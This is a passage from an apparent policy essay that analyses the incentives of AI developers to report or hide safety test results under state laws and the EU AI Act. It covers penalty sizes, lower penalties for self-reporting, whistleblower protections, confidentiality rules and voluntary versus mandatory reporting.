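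Suppose reporting a result would delay a launch and cost the developer $50 million. Under California's law, the penalty for a single violation is at most $1 million, so the developer would gain by hiding the result even if it was certain to be caught. New York and Illinois punish later violations more heavily, with penalties of up to $3 million each. A court might count each missing result as a separate violation, so hiding 20 could cost up to $58 million, but the developer would still expect to gain unless the chance of being caught was above 86 per cent.

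European fines are much larger. Fryer cites the AI Act's maximum of 7 per cent of a company's global revenue, but that is for the most serious violations. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent, which is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A 10 per cent chance of discovery would then be enough to deter the company from hiding the result.

The overseer can raise either the chance of discovery, p, or the fine, F. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) discusses this as a choice between the certainty and the severity of penalties. Raising the fine costs the government little, but courts may hesitate to impose an enormous one for a missing document. Raising the chance of discovery takes auditors and time, but there are only a handful of leading developers, so an overseer can visit each one every year and choose at random which models and tests to examine closely.

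The formula leaves out other costs of being caught, such as lost customers, lawsuits and a refused insurance claim. These may matter more to a large developer than a $1 million fine.

### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that governments can save money by fining people less if they report their own violations. Suppose a company that breaks a safety rule faces a 10 per cent chance of a $600 million fine, which costs it $60 million on average. It would report the violation if it could pay $59 million instead. It would still have almost as much reason to obey the rule, because breaking it would cost only $1 million less on average.

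Self-reporting reduces the number of audits an overseer needs because it leaves fewer companies to investigate. Suppose developers release 40 models a year, ten of them in breach of a rule, and the overseer audits one in four, or ten models. If the developers of the ten in breach report themselves, the overseer can audit one in four of the remaining 30 with seven or eight audits. Or it can keep doing ten audits and raise the chance of catching a developer that stays silent from one in four to one in three.

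Overseers should treat a bad test result more gently than a violation, because a developer that finds a danger hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. In the earlier example, reporting already costs the developer $50 million in delay, while hiding the result costs $60 million on average. Any extra charge for reporting has to be below $10 million, or the developer will stay silent. Even a small charge would give it another reason not to run the test. An overseer that wants to see bad results should probably charge developers nothing for reporting them promptly and penalize only those that hide them.

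None of the three state laws sets a lower penalty for a developer that admits to a missing report. In California, the amount depends on how severe the violation was, which might let a court consider an early admission, but a developer can't rely on that.

### Employees who know about a hidden result

Employees can also reveal a hidden result. Suppose 20 people at a company know about one, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10 per cent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 2 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 33 per cent.

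Suppose audits alone would find the result 12.5 per cent of the time. If the employees might also report it, the chance of discovery rises to 21 per cent without legal protection and 42 per cent with it. To deter a company that would gain $50 million by hiding the result, the penalty would have to be about $240 million without protection and $120 million with it. These figures assume that each employee decides independently, but one person's decision to speak may encourage others, and a threat from management may silence everyone.

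California and Illinois forbid developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and tell the person who made a report each month what they are doing about it. In a California court, an employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

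These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator, or an engineer on another team who discovers a hidden result, would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The protections apply to reports made to authorities or within the company and don't mention the press, so these sections would not have protected the staff who described unreleased models to Axios.

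### Secrecy, cost and voluntary reporting

Detailed test results can help attackers if the results leak, and an office that holds every developer's reports is an attractive target for spies. The state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The laws also exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests.

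These precautions limit how much pressure the laws put on developers. Customers can't tell whether a developer sent the state an alarming summary or a reassuring one, so the confidential reports help officials but don't lead customers to reward the safer company.

Reporting also costs money, and the burden is heavier for smaller companies. A $5 million audit would take 1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million a year, but only 0.01 per cent at one earning $50 billion. The states therefore exempt smaller developers from most of the duties. The California Legislature acknowledged, however, that smaller companies' models might also become catastrophically dangerous and require further laws.

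Fryer warns that badly designed rules can do harm. He writes that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that were better than people at choosing candidates on merit, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. This is his own account and concerns discrimination law, but AI developers could respond similarly to reporting laws, by dropping useful tests. Guerreiro and colleagues add that dominant companies may shape regulation to suit themselves. OpenAI supports the states' approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState. It may sincerely want one clear set of rules, but a large company can also afford compliance more easily than a new rival.

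Some people prefer voluntary reporting. In 2024 Noam Kolt and colleagues argued that developers should report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and civil society, so that everyone could respond to new risks sooner. A voluntary scheme can start without a new law and change quickly as tests improve. Staff may also write more frankly if nobody can use their report to fine the company. The weakness of a voluntary scheme is selection, because developers can leave out alarming results.

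By September 2025, California's legislators had decided that voluntary reporting wasn't enough. SB 53 says that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks a normal practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law still builds on the voluntary system, because a developer can publish the required information in the system card it already produces.

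Federal rules could replace parts of the state laws. California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. The Illinois General Assembly was stricter, allowing a federal standard to replace the state's law only if it also requires independent audits at least as demanding as the state's. The voluntary framework that the White House settled on in August 2026 would not qualify unless it made such audits compulsory.
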